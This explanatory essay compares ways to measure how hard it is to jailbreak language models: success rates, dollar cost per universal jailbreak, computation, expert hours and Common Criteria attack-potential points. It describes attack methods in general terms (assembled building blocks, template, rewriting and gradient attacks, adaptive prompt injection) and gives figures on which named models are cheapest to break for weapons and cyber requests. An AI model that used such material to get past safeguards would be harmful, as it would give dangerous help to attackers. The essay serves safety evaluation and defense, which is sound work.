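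Testers can also save successful attacks and replay them, as Jain and colleagues did, but a saved attack doesn't adapt to the next defense. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model also worked on Llama with the same defense, so replaying old attacks can confirm an earlier result but may reveal little about a new system.

The result also depends on the testers' skill. When Jain and colleagues used three language models as attackers, the three together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Two companies that hire different red teams therefore can't compare their results directly. The testers' skill matters less when an attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A working jailbreak proves a weakness no matter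 who found it, as a working fake does in a biometric penetration test.

Another objection is that adaptive tests have no natural stopping point. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The same defense could therefore be reported as blocking 95% of attacks or 37%, depending on when the testers stopped. The automated search of Nasr and colleagues usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, but they expect that several separate runs would have found more.

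Finally, an attacker with unlimited resources may not resemble a real one. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if someone can beat it in a day with a group of ordinary processors. When their search succeeded, it typically took only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense.

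However, even 13 queries could be too many for someone whose account gets closed after ten, and most people who try a jailbreak lack a research team's skill and software. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues likewise think developers may have made progress against average attacks, but very little against the worst ones.

The strongest testers may be able to break any defense. By December 2025, Davies and the team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model they had tested, but one took them ten minutes and another took more than seven hours. Reporting only whether a model was jailbroken would give both the same result.

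## The case for reporting what it costs to break a defense

People who favor reporting how much effort a break takes would publish both the ten minutes and the seven hours. "Every frontier AI model has a price to break," according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Testers can measure what a break requires in dollars, hours of skilled work or computation.

Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, want language models rated the same way, because a test that allows ten attempts would report the same 100% attack success rate for a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth.

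Reporting a price also helps in reasoning about attackers who can choose between models. If one chatbot refuses them, they can try another, so the cheapest model to break matters most for preventing an attack.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the cost of breaking four leading models with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues had assembled from 67 building blocks. Of the jailbreaks, 1,000 were assembled at random and 500 by an expert. The building blocks are 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions that support it, 17 ways of transforming the text, and 6 follow-up messages.

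The 360 harmful goals covered five domains equally: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every candidate on every goal would have taken more than two million responses across the four models, so Timm and colleagues used a three-stage filter:

| Stage | Goals per domain | Share the candidate must break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | At least 50% |
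| 3 | All 72 | At least 75% |

A candidate that passed the third stage for a given model and domain counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage probably discarded few good candidates, because a jailbreak with an independent 75% chance of success on each of the eight goals would break fewer than four of them only about 3% of the time.

These were the results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
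|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |

Timm and colleagues also sent each goal ten times without a jailbreak, to see whether asking again would work. Grok answered 15 of the 360 goals at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repetition therefore can't explain the hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

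Random search found none in biology, even for Grok and Gemini. Gemini's service blocked nearly all unaltered biological requests before the model wrote anything, but almost none of the requests in the other four domains. Google had probably put its strongest filters where it saw the greatest danger. A single price for the whole model would hide this difference between domains.

A newer model isn't necessarily harder to break. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in every other domain they included at least as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. They included none in any domain against the previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

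FAR.AI plans to add models as developers release them, since the July prices apply only to the versions it tested. Gray Swan has tested newer models, but its break rates per attempt don't measure the cost of a universal jailbreak.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini.

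An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 that worked on Grok may be versions of the same idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for someone who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first success:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight goals and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. The attacker tries each remaining candidate 103 times in total. That is the smallest sample that can distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one.

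Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates survive the first eight goals, and one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak. Leaving out the last correction:

attempts per candidate = 8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75

expected cost = $0.10 × 12.75 × 50 = $64

An attacker who skipped the screening and gave every candidate 103 attempts would pay $0.10 × 103 × 50 = $515 for the same jailbreak.

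The correction for near-duplicates depends on how many building blocks the successful candidates share. For ten equally good jailbreaks with nothing distinctive in common, the correction is 1 and doesn't change the cost. If each pair overlaps by half, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and if all ten use the same building blocks, it is 10. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one technique are one weakness, and that finding a single weakness is harder than finding any one of ten separate ones.

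That reasoning is debatable. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success takes the same number of tries on average whether or not the ten are alike. The correction may be more useful to the developer, who could perhaps fix ten similar jailbreaks with one change but would need several for ten different ones.

These are the corrected estimates:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
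|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is over $14,200 in every domain, which is a statistical limit for cases where testers found nothing. Because this limit is the same for all four models, it can't show which is strongest in biology.

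The estimation method can reverse a ranking of domains by cost. FAR.AI's launch statement gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its cheapest domain. In the corrected estimates, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke. This is probably because many of the successful cyber jailbreaks were similar, which lowers a simple average but raises the corrected cost.

The size of the gap between models also depends on the method. FAR.AI describes the spread in price as more than a hundredfold, which is true of the averages. By the median across domains, the limit for Claude and GPT is at least 87 times Grok's cost if the attacker screens candidates, and at least 15 times if not. But the models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is better supported than any of the dollar amounts.

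Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated cost, even though a stricter threshold should make a jailbreak harder to find. The formula in the appendix gives about 140 attempts to confirm a jailbreak at a threshold of 60%, but only 25 at 90%. Part of the "cost to break" is therefore the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, which a real attacker may not bother to do.

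### What makes the price too high or too low

Errors by the judge probably make the models look more expensive to break than they are. If FAR.AI's scorers missed 23.6% of every candidate's successes, as they did in the sample that people labeled, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of the goals would appear to work on only 69% and would fall short of the 75% threshold:

0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 = 0.69

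In biology, the scorers missed 33%. These errors can't have been spread evenly, because even a perfect jailbreak would then have scored only 67%, and the expert's candidates did pass the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. The errors were probably more common for vague or partial answers. Some jailbreaks that worked may still be missing from the count, especially in biology.

The same problem is unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. People checked 100 random responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review they found no successful jailbreaks that the scorers had missed.

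The price is also based on a random search. The expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok, and 26 times as often on Gemini. They also tended to work in more domains. The expert didn't tailor them to any model, and Timm and colleagues expect that tailoring would produce even more universal jailbreaks. The expert and the random search succeeded most in the same domains, so random search seems to be a reasonable way to find the domains where a model is weak. However, it seems to underestimate how often a skilled person would succeed.

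The test also leaves out adaptive attacks, which might break a model that withstood all 1,500 fixed candidates. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains that the test is deliberately easier than it could be.

Other omissions make the price too low. It covers only what the attacker pays the developer for responses. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would also have to collect the building blocks, write the software and judge the answers. The formula also has no term for closed accounts, although an attacker who sends a company hundreds of requests about weapons may need many accounts.

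Finally, Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. They cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made models less capable, and newer research in which this effect disappeared as models improved. A $58 jailbreak that produces wrong instructions is less dangerous than its price suggests, but a developer shouldn't assume the instructions will be wrong.

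### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used the test to define a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The standard doesn't set a minimum cost, but Timm and colleagues label costs below $500 weak, costs from $500 to $5,000 moderate, and higher costs strong.

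A model that fails the standard can be broken by attacks that its competitors already stop. The defenses are all public, and more than one developer uses them in its products. FAR.AI therefore argues that failing is a choice rather than a limit of the technology, and suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

Passing means much less. FAR.AI emphasizes that finding no universal jailbreak in this test doesn't certify a model as secure, because the test covers only some attacks and some kinds of harm. The standard is a minimum, whereas the FIDO Alliance uses its limits for fake fingers and faces to decide whether to certify a product.

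### Measuring cost in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. This figure doesn't depend on which processor the attacker uses or what a company charges, and it can be added up across the different parts of an attack. They estimate the operations for one pass through a model as:

operations = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens.

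They tested ten small open-weight models with three kinds of attack. The first applies a random template from a fixed set. The second uses another language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. The third is a gradient attack, which uses the target's internals to refine a string of text added to the request. Each attack had up to ten steps per request.

For each number of steps, they plotted the average computation used per request against the share of requests broken. They call the result a risk-compute curve. Their main summary figure is the computation at which the curve first reaches 50%. These are some of the results on 200 harmful requests, in trillions of operations:

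| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after its first round of training on example answers | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| The same Qwen 3 with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

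More training didn't always make a model harder to break. Tulu 3 was most resistant after its first round of training on example answers, and two later rounds made it easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later rounds contained too few adversarial examples and rewarded the model in ways that weakened its refusals.

Extra safety training for Qwen 3 increased the computation needed for the template and rewriting attacks but reduced it for the gradient attack. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, which needed only about 16% more computation after the training. For the safety-trained model, the computation needed to reach 50% also differed about fivefold between types of harm.

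The full curves contain information that the 50% figure leaves out. Under the rewriting attack, the original Qwen 3 was more resistant than the safety-trained version at low compute budgets but less resistant at high ones. Neither the rewriting attack nor the gradient attack reached 50% on the early Tulu 3, but the rewriting attack succeeded on seven times as many requests for the same computation, averaged over the curve.

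In another experiment, added text refined on the smallest Qwen 2.5 model succeeded on 15% of the requests when used against a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Spending more computation on the small model soon stopped helping. An attacker can therefore do some of the work on a small model, which takes less computation to run, without querying the target.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that gradient attacks took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen 2.5 model as on the smallest. They conclude that larger models are much more resistant, but most of the increase probably comes from model size. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation. The success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, which suggests a more modest gain in resistance.

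The absolute figures also call for caution. By the paper's own formula, one call to the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model reading about 2,000 tokens, takes about 32 trillion operations. That is more than the paper reports for some entire attacks, although its totals are supposed to include the judge. Comparisons between attacks on the same model are probably more reliable than the totals.

Even a gradient attack, one of the more computation-heavy methods, took only 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. For models this small, the computation required is useful for comparing attacks, but it won't stop anyone who has a suitable processor. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test the large closed models in FAR.AI's study, and they measured the computation needed to jailbreak a model for individual requests, not to find a universal jailbreak.

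### Measuring cost in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests since November 2023. The report's main result on safeguards was that the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

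These appear to be the ten minutes and seven hours that Davies described earlier that month. Davies also compared current models from different companies, and the time to break them ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate filters, rather than to smarter models. In data from a competition with Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness.

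Hours of expert work include the thinking needed to find an attack that isn't in any toolkit, which FAR.AI's dollar figure leaves out. The institute's experts can also respond to what a model does. The hours figure is therefore more relevant to a determined attacker, but harder for others to reproduce.

The 40-fold improvement may be misleading, because the two times don't cover the same work. The ten minutes don't include the time it took to discover the public attack that the team used. The seven hours for the second model probably include a search for a new attack. In Common Criteria terms, the first figure is mostly exploitation, while the second also includes identification.

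The team's skill also changes over time. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress, the attackers developed more sophisticated methods. If the team was better by the time it attacked the second model, the hours understate how much the defense improved. The institute could separate the two effects by having the same team attack an old model and a new one in the same month, with the same prior knowledge. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

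### From a cost to a risk

Seven hours would probably deter someone who is just curious, but not someone who has spent a year planning an attack. To judge whether it is long enough, a developer needs to estimate how many people would keep trying and what they could do if they succeeded.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then enters that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the added effort would discourage misuse. The developer can update the estimate while the product is in use, to notice when the risk rises and respond.

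A much simplified version shows how this works:

extra successful attacks per year = people who try × share who persist until they break the safeguards × increase in each person's chance of success

Suppose 200 people a year want to use a chatbot for a certain kind of attack, and its help would raise each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Without safeguards, the chatbot would add 200 × 0.02 = 4 successful attacks a year. The safeguards reduce that number by making people give up:

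| Time to break the safeguards | Share who persist | Extra successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 3.6 |
| 7 hours | 10% | 0.4 |
| 7 hours | 50% | 2.0 |

The second and third rows have the same safeguards and differ only in how determined the attackers are. Making the jailbreak take about 40 times as long cuts the risk by a factor of nine when attackers are less determined, but by less than half when they are more determined. The developer can measure the time but has to guess what share of attackers will persist, because there is little data on would-be attackers.

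The simple version also treats all attackers as equally able. The people who persist for seven hours may be more capable than those who give up, in which case the safeguards mostly stop the least dangerous people. A jailbreak that takes a red team seven hours may also take a novice weeks, or a few minutes if the novice finds it online.

Despite these problems, the calculation makes the developer's assumptions visible. A critic who thinks half of the attackers would persist can replace 10% with 50% and see how the result changes. The formula can't use "95% of attacks blocked", because that figure doesn't measure how much work an attacker needs to do.

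### Different units give different rankings

The main practical objection is that the easiest attack depends on whether testers measure effort in dollars, hours or computation. On the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the rewriting attack broke 97% of requests within ten steps and the templates broke 94%, so the rewriting attack looks slightly better when testers count steps. But it needed 70% more computation than the templates to break half of the requests.

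FAR.AI's two searches show a similar conflict. The expert's candidates succeeded far more often, so an attacker who used them would pay for fewer responses. But hiring such an expert for a day would probably cost more than the $58 that random search cost on average. So the expert method is cheaper for a skilled person with plenty of free time, while random search is cheaper for someone with a little money, no experience and FAR.AI's software.

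Some units can also make a defense look stronger when it hasn't changed. If a developer doubled the price of its service, the dollar cost of a jailbreak would double, and the model would look twice as secure. Counting computing operations avoids this, but makes a bigger model look more secure because each response takes more computation. Counting the attacker's calls to the model avoids both problems, but ignores work that the attacker does elsewhere.

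Converting everything to dollars would hide these differences, since the conversion depends on the attacker's wages and equipment. Listing the hours, calls, computation and fees separately is more informative because it lets readers apply their own prices.

### The cheapest known break is an upper limit

A more basic objection is that nobody knows the true cost of breaking a defense. It is the cost of the cheapest attack that works, including attacks nobody has thought of. Testers can report only the cheapest one they found, and someone else may find a cheaper one the next day.

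Whether a cheaper method exists matters much more for a strong model than for a weak one. If FAR.AI can find a universal jailbreak for Grok for $58, a cheaper method would only strengthen the conclusion that Grok needs better safeguards. But the $14,200 estimate for Claude Fable 5 covers only random search through FAR.AI's building blocks, so it doesn't establish a minimum price for breaking the model. A different method might do it for $500, and the estimate would still be correct for random search.

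The measured effort can depend heavily on which attack methods evaluators try. If Ehghaghi and colleagues had tried only the gradient attack on the final version of Tulu 3, they would have reported about 504 trillion operations. The templates needed about 26 trillion, a twentieth of that. Common Criteria addresses this problem by specifying how thoroughly evaluators must search at each level.

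## The case for grading jailbreaks by attack potential

The price of a jailbreak doesn't show which attackers could break a defense. Suppose a jailbreak takes two weeks of an expert's time, which a company would value at $10,000. Someone with $10,000 may never find such an expert, while the expert could do the work themselves and spend almost nothing.

People who favor grading by attack potential would list what a jailbreak requires, such as time, skill and access, and then state how capable an attacker the defense can withstand. Common Criteria evaluators already do this for other products. They normally use a standard level such as Moderate, but a developer can also describe the expected attackers one factor at a time, for example as experts with specialized equipment.

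The list would also help a developer decide what to fix. Stricter identity checks might stop the easiest jailbreak if it needs dozens of accounts, but they would do little if it needs a leaked description of the filters.

### Existing schemes for AI systems

No one appears to have published a full attack potential scale for language models. The closest effort is *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a planned standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but it covers image recognition, as in face scanners and self-driving cars.

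According to the proposal, a practical reason for the standard is that there is too much public research on deep learning for Common Criteria evaluators to search. From 2022 to 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness. A suitable points table would let evaluators set aside attacks that take more effort than the product has to withstand.

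The general table in the CEM, the Common Criteria evaluation manual, has nothing specific to deep learning, so ISO/IEC wants to restate the table's factors in researchers' terms, such as whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much processor time an attack takes and how many queries it needs. For low-risk personal uses, evaluators would concentrate on attackers who know almost nothing about the model. For self-driving cars, they would assume the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and defense.

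By February 2026, ISO/IEC was circulating comments on a working draft. One of the project's editors planned to cover threats to language models and AI agents in an October talk, according to the International Common Criteria Conference page *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). A separate ISO/IEC project is adding notes on AI to Common Criteria and the CEM.

European standards for biometric products cover machine learning and attack potential separately. Under CEN's *European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a working draft, a product fails at the EU's "High" assurance level if even one attack within the evaluation's maximum attack potential succeeds. The draft's chapter on machine learning deals instead with retraining, which can make test results out of date. A product that keeps learning in use needs a new test after four days, unless its developer sets another interval.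 The interval then doubles if the results hold up and halves if they get worse. These decisions depend on how well the product recognizes genuine users, not on how hard it is to attack. CEN published the specification in May 2026 as *Requirements for biometric products* (2026).

ENISA has also considered attack potential for AI, but its *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024) takes the levels from a general method for assessing risks across an industry.

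Researchers who rate attacks on language models tend to use broader categories. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) sorts attacks into low, medium and high sophistication. An attack rates as high if it takes specialized skills or tools, or in-depth knowledge of the model, so two attacks can get the same label for different reasons. *RMF* (2024), a scheme for machine learning models in general, comes closer to attack potential because it includes the attacker's knowledge, the time an attack takes and the minimum hardware it needs.

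*LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies two established methods for rating software weaknesses, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and the OWASP Risk Rating. Only the OWASP method accounts for the attacker's skill. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) also uses CVSS, and borrows the ratings of similar software flaws when an attack on a language model has no match. Its CVSS ratings describe conditions, such as whether a user has to do something for the attack to work, but not whether the attacker needed an hour or a month.

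Scoring schemes for jailbreak reports concentrate on the damage. The website 0din.ai, which accepts jailbreaks for bounties, scores them from 0 to 10 with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

A jailbreak scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality. The score would be the same whether anyone could copy the prompt in a minute or only an expert could make it work. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal does include ease of deployment, but not the effort needed to find the jailbreak.

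### What each factor could mean for a jailbreak

The following mapping is a proposal, not part of any standard. It uses the CEM's five factors and one from biometrics:

| Factor | Meaning for a jailbreak | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the jailbreak and run it | Under a day | Over six months |
| Expertise | Skill at jailbreaking, and skill in the harmful field | None in either | Expert in both |
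| Knowledge of the product | What the attacker knows about the filters and monitors | Public information | Details that only a few employees know |
| Window of opportunity | Queries and accounts the attacker needs before a ban | A downloaded model | At least 100 accounts, or a month of access |
| Equipment | Computation and attack models | A laptop | Several kinds of custom-built attack software |
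| Checking the answer | Ability to tell whether the answer is correct | Obvious at once | Requires experiments |

**Time.** Chatbots can respond differently to the same prompt, so a jailbreak may take luck as well as work. This is awkward for Common Criteria, which assumes that a product reacts to the same input in the same way, as ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) explains. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a guide to rating attacks on chips in connected devices, has a rule that could help. If an attack depends on chance, evaluators count the time it takes to have a 50% chance of success. For a jailbreak with an independent 1% chance per try, that means 69 tries:

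1 − 0.99^69 = 0.50

At two minutes per try, the attack would take about 2.3 hours. GlobalPlatform also assumes that people work eight hours a day and scripts run 24 hours a day. Eighty hours of expert work therefore takes ten working days, while 80 hours of automated search takes less than four days.

**Expertise.** Getting chemistry information out of a chatbot may take skill in both jailbreaking and chemistry, which one person may not have. The CEM gives 8 points to an attack that needs experts in two clearly different fields, but only 3 to an attack that needs several proficient people, the same as for one proficient person. It gives 6 points to an attack that needs one expert, whether in jailbreaking or chemistry. Testers should therefore rate the two skills separately before they assign points.

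The **knowledge** factor covers what an attacker must know about the particular defense, such as how its filters work and when they block an answer. Attackers can also learn about filters by probing them. O'Donoghue asks whether to count such reverse engineering as time, so that the attacker needs no inside knowledge. Testers have to count it as either time or knowledge, because counting it as both would count the same obstacle twice.

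**Window of opportunity.** The CEM counts copies of a product, but chatbot testers could count accounts instead. Needing fewer than ten accounts for less than a day would be easy access, and fewer than 100 for less than a month would be moderate. The CEM also has a rating for attacks that are impossible because someone would detect the attacker too soon. That rating doesn't apply when attackers can reach the product over a network, so a chatbot's developer shouldn't claim it just for closing accounts.

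**Equipment.** A laptop and free attack scripts count as standard equipment. An attack program that takes a lot of work to write is specialized, and a privately trained model for writing jailbreaks could be bespoke. GlobalPlatform notes that evaluators may have to treat bespoke equipment as specialized if attackers can rent it, as they can powerful processors.

**Checking the answer** is a rough counterpart of BEAT's factor for getting the victim's biometric characteristic, because a chatbot's answer is of little use to an attacker who can't tell whether it is correct. It is only a rough counterpart because someone making a fake finger needs the print before the attack, while a jailbreaker checks the answer afterward. How hard it is to check depends mostly on the subject. People can test computer code by running it, but checking an answer about chemistry may take a trained chemist or an experiment.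 The CEM has no points for this factor, so testers could rate it in words, from immediate to difficult, and leave it out of the total.

### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

Suppose testers find two universal jailbreaks for the same chatbot. For the first, a layman copies a prompt from a website and uses it for an hour on one account. For the second, a jailbreaking expert works for two weeks with public information and specialized software. The expert needs 30 accounts because the company keeps closing them. These are the scores with the CEM's points:

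| Factor | Copied prompt | Expert's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 1 | 16 |
| Attack potential | Basic | Moderate |

The chatbot fails every AVA_VAN level as long as the copied prompt works. If the company blocks that prompt and nobody finds another easy jailbreak, the chatbot could meet AVA_VAN.3, which requires it to withstand attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential.

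The company can use a method from the CEM to decide whether AVA_VAN.3 is enough. The company scores every attack that must not succeed and chooses a level that covers the highest score. Suppose the most capable attacker it wants to stop is a chemistry student who has learned some jailbreaking. The student spends three weeks on the attack (4 points), is proficient (3), uses public information (0), has moderate access (4) and works on a laptop (0). The total is 11 points, which is rated Enhanced-Basic, so AVA_VAN.3 is enough.

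The result can change if testers got one factor of the expert's attack wrong:

| Change to the expert's attack | Total | Attack potential |
|---|---|---|
| It takes one day | 14 | Moderate |
| It takes two months | 21 | High |
| A proficient person can do it | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| It also needs an expert chemist | 18 | Moderate |
| It needs sensitive information about the filters | 23 | High |
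| It needs only a few accounts for less than a day | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| It needs 100 accounts | 22 | High |
| It works with standard equipment | 12 | Enhanced-Basic |

Six of the eight changes move the attack to another band, and in the three Enhanced-Basic cases the chatbot no longer meets AVA_VAN.3. The copied prompt's rating is less sensitive to such errors. Even if only an expert could use it, the prompt would score 7 points and stay in the Basic band.

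Account bans have a large effect on the rating. If bans forced the expert to use 100 accounts instead of 30, the attack would move from Moderate to High with the same model and filters. Without limits on access, the attack would score 12 points and be rated Enhanced-Basic. Testers could report the total both with and without bans, especially if the company left the testers' accounts open and they had to estimate how many a real attacker would lose.

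Testers may also have to estimate how long an attack takes. GlobalPlatform's laboratories rate the attack with the lowest potential, but if the evaluation is too short to carry it out, they can test a faster attack that needs more resources. Jailbreak testers could similarly use a filter's internal scores to find a jailbreak in a day, then estimate how long an outsider without those scores would need.

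### Do the points suit language models?

Nobody has calibrated the CEM's points for language models, and its time scale fits them particularly badly. The ten minutes and seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute reported would both score 0 because both are under a day, so the roughly 40-fold improvement wouldn't add a point. GlobalPlatform's table, which it took from the smartcard method, distinguishes an hour from a day, but only by one point for finding an attack and three for repeating it.

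Vehicle security researchers use nearly the same point system and have had problems with it. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) rates the time and expertise an attack requires based on what experts know at the time. In its examples, changes in that knowledge move a score by up to 16 points, while the bands for high, medium and low feasibility are 14, 6 and 5 points wide. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) leaves out elapsed time because it would distort the ratings of attacks that exploit camera hardware. Leaving out a factor can only lower the total score, so the bands would also have to change for the labels to keep their meaning.

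Supporters can reply that evaluators following the CEM are supposed to adjust the points to the technology, as in the smartcard method. Language models would need their own points table and a way to test it. Several teams could score the same jailbreaks independently, and people with the stated skills and resources could then try to reproduce them. If proficient people needed an hour for a jailbreak that the teams had rated at a week, the teams' scores would be too high. The ISO/IEC editors haven't reached this stage, and ICCC lists a trial of their points on a model product as a possible later project.

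Another objection is that adding points assumes an attacker can make up for lacking one resource by having more of another. Common Criteria recognizes that this works only to some degree. An expert can write software instead of buying it, but someone with no skill might not find the expert's jailbreak even with six months and 100 accounts. That person would still have 27 points, 17 for time and 10 for access, well above the 16 that the attack requires.

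The alternative is to compare the factors one by one and count an attack as feasible only if the attacker has enough of each. This would correctly rule out the unskilled person, but it would also rule out an expert who doesn't have attack software yet but could write it. Comparing factors separately probably makes more sense for expertise and inside knowledge than for accounts and computation, which are easier to buy.

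*LLM in the Middle* suggests that attackers may no longer need much knowledge, since they can use existing exploits or ask a language model for help, and that resources may matter more. If the invented expert's attack required no expertise, it would score 10 points and fall to Enhanced-Basic. But skill still mattered in FAR.AI's test, where the expert's candidates did far better than random ones.

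A band can also be as hard to interpret as a percentage. *LLM in the Middle* rates one attack medium with an overall OWASP score of 33.1 and another high with a score of 32.1, probably because the label depends on separate ratings for likelihood and impact. Someone who saw only the labels wouldn't know how close the scores were.

Attacks with the same total can also require different defenses. Suppose an employee who knows critical details of the filters could break the chatbot within a week (1 point for time and 11 for knowledge). The employee is proficient (3), has easy access (1) and uses a laptop (0). The total is 16, the same as the outside expert's. Stricter account bans would slow the expert but hardly affect the employee.

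For this reason, testers should publish the rating for each factor along with the band. ISO/IEC's proposal suggests researchers could do the same in papers about new attacks. Readers who think 30 accounts are easy to get could then substitute their own rating.

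## Whether effort still counts once a jailbreak is shared or automated

Someone who wants to fool fingerprint readers with gelatin has to get each victim's print and make a new fake from it, whereas a jailbreak prompt is text that anyone who has it can copy. If the team Davies described had published its seven-hour attack, the next person might have needed only minutes to jailbreak the same model.

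People who favor reporting effort, as a cost or as attack potential, have to explain why seven hours of work matters if only the first attacker has to do it. Supporters of a shared set of attacks can reply that most attackers will copy published jailbreaks, so a test should use those jailbreaks too.

Common Criteria scores the effort of finding an attack (identification) separately from the effort of repeating it (exploitation). Suppose an expert with standard equipment and public information takes 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Under the smartcard point system, identification scores 8 points. If every later attacker had to repeat the work, exploitation would add 10, and the chatbot would resist attackers with Basic potential. If a layman can copy the prompt in five minutes, exploitation adds only 2, and the chatbot gets no rating.

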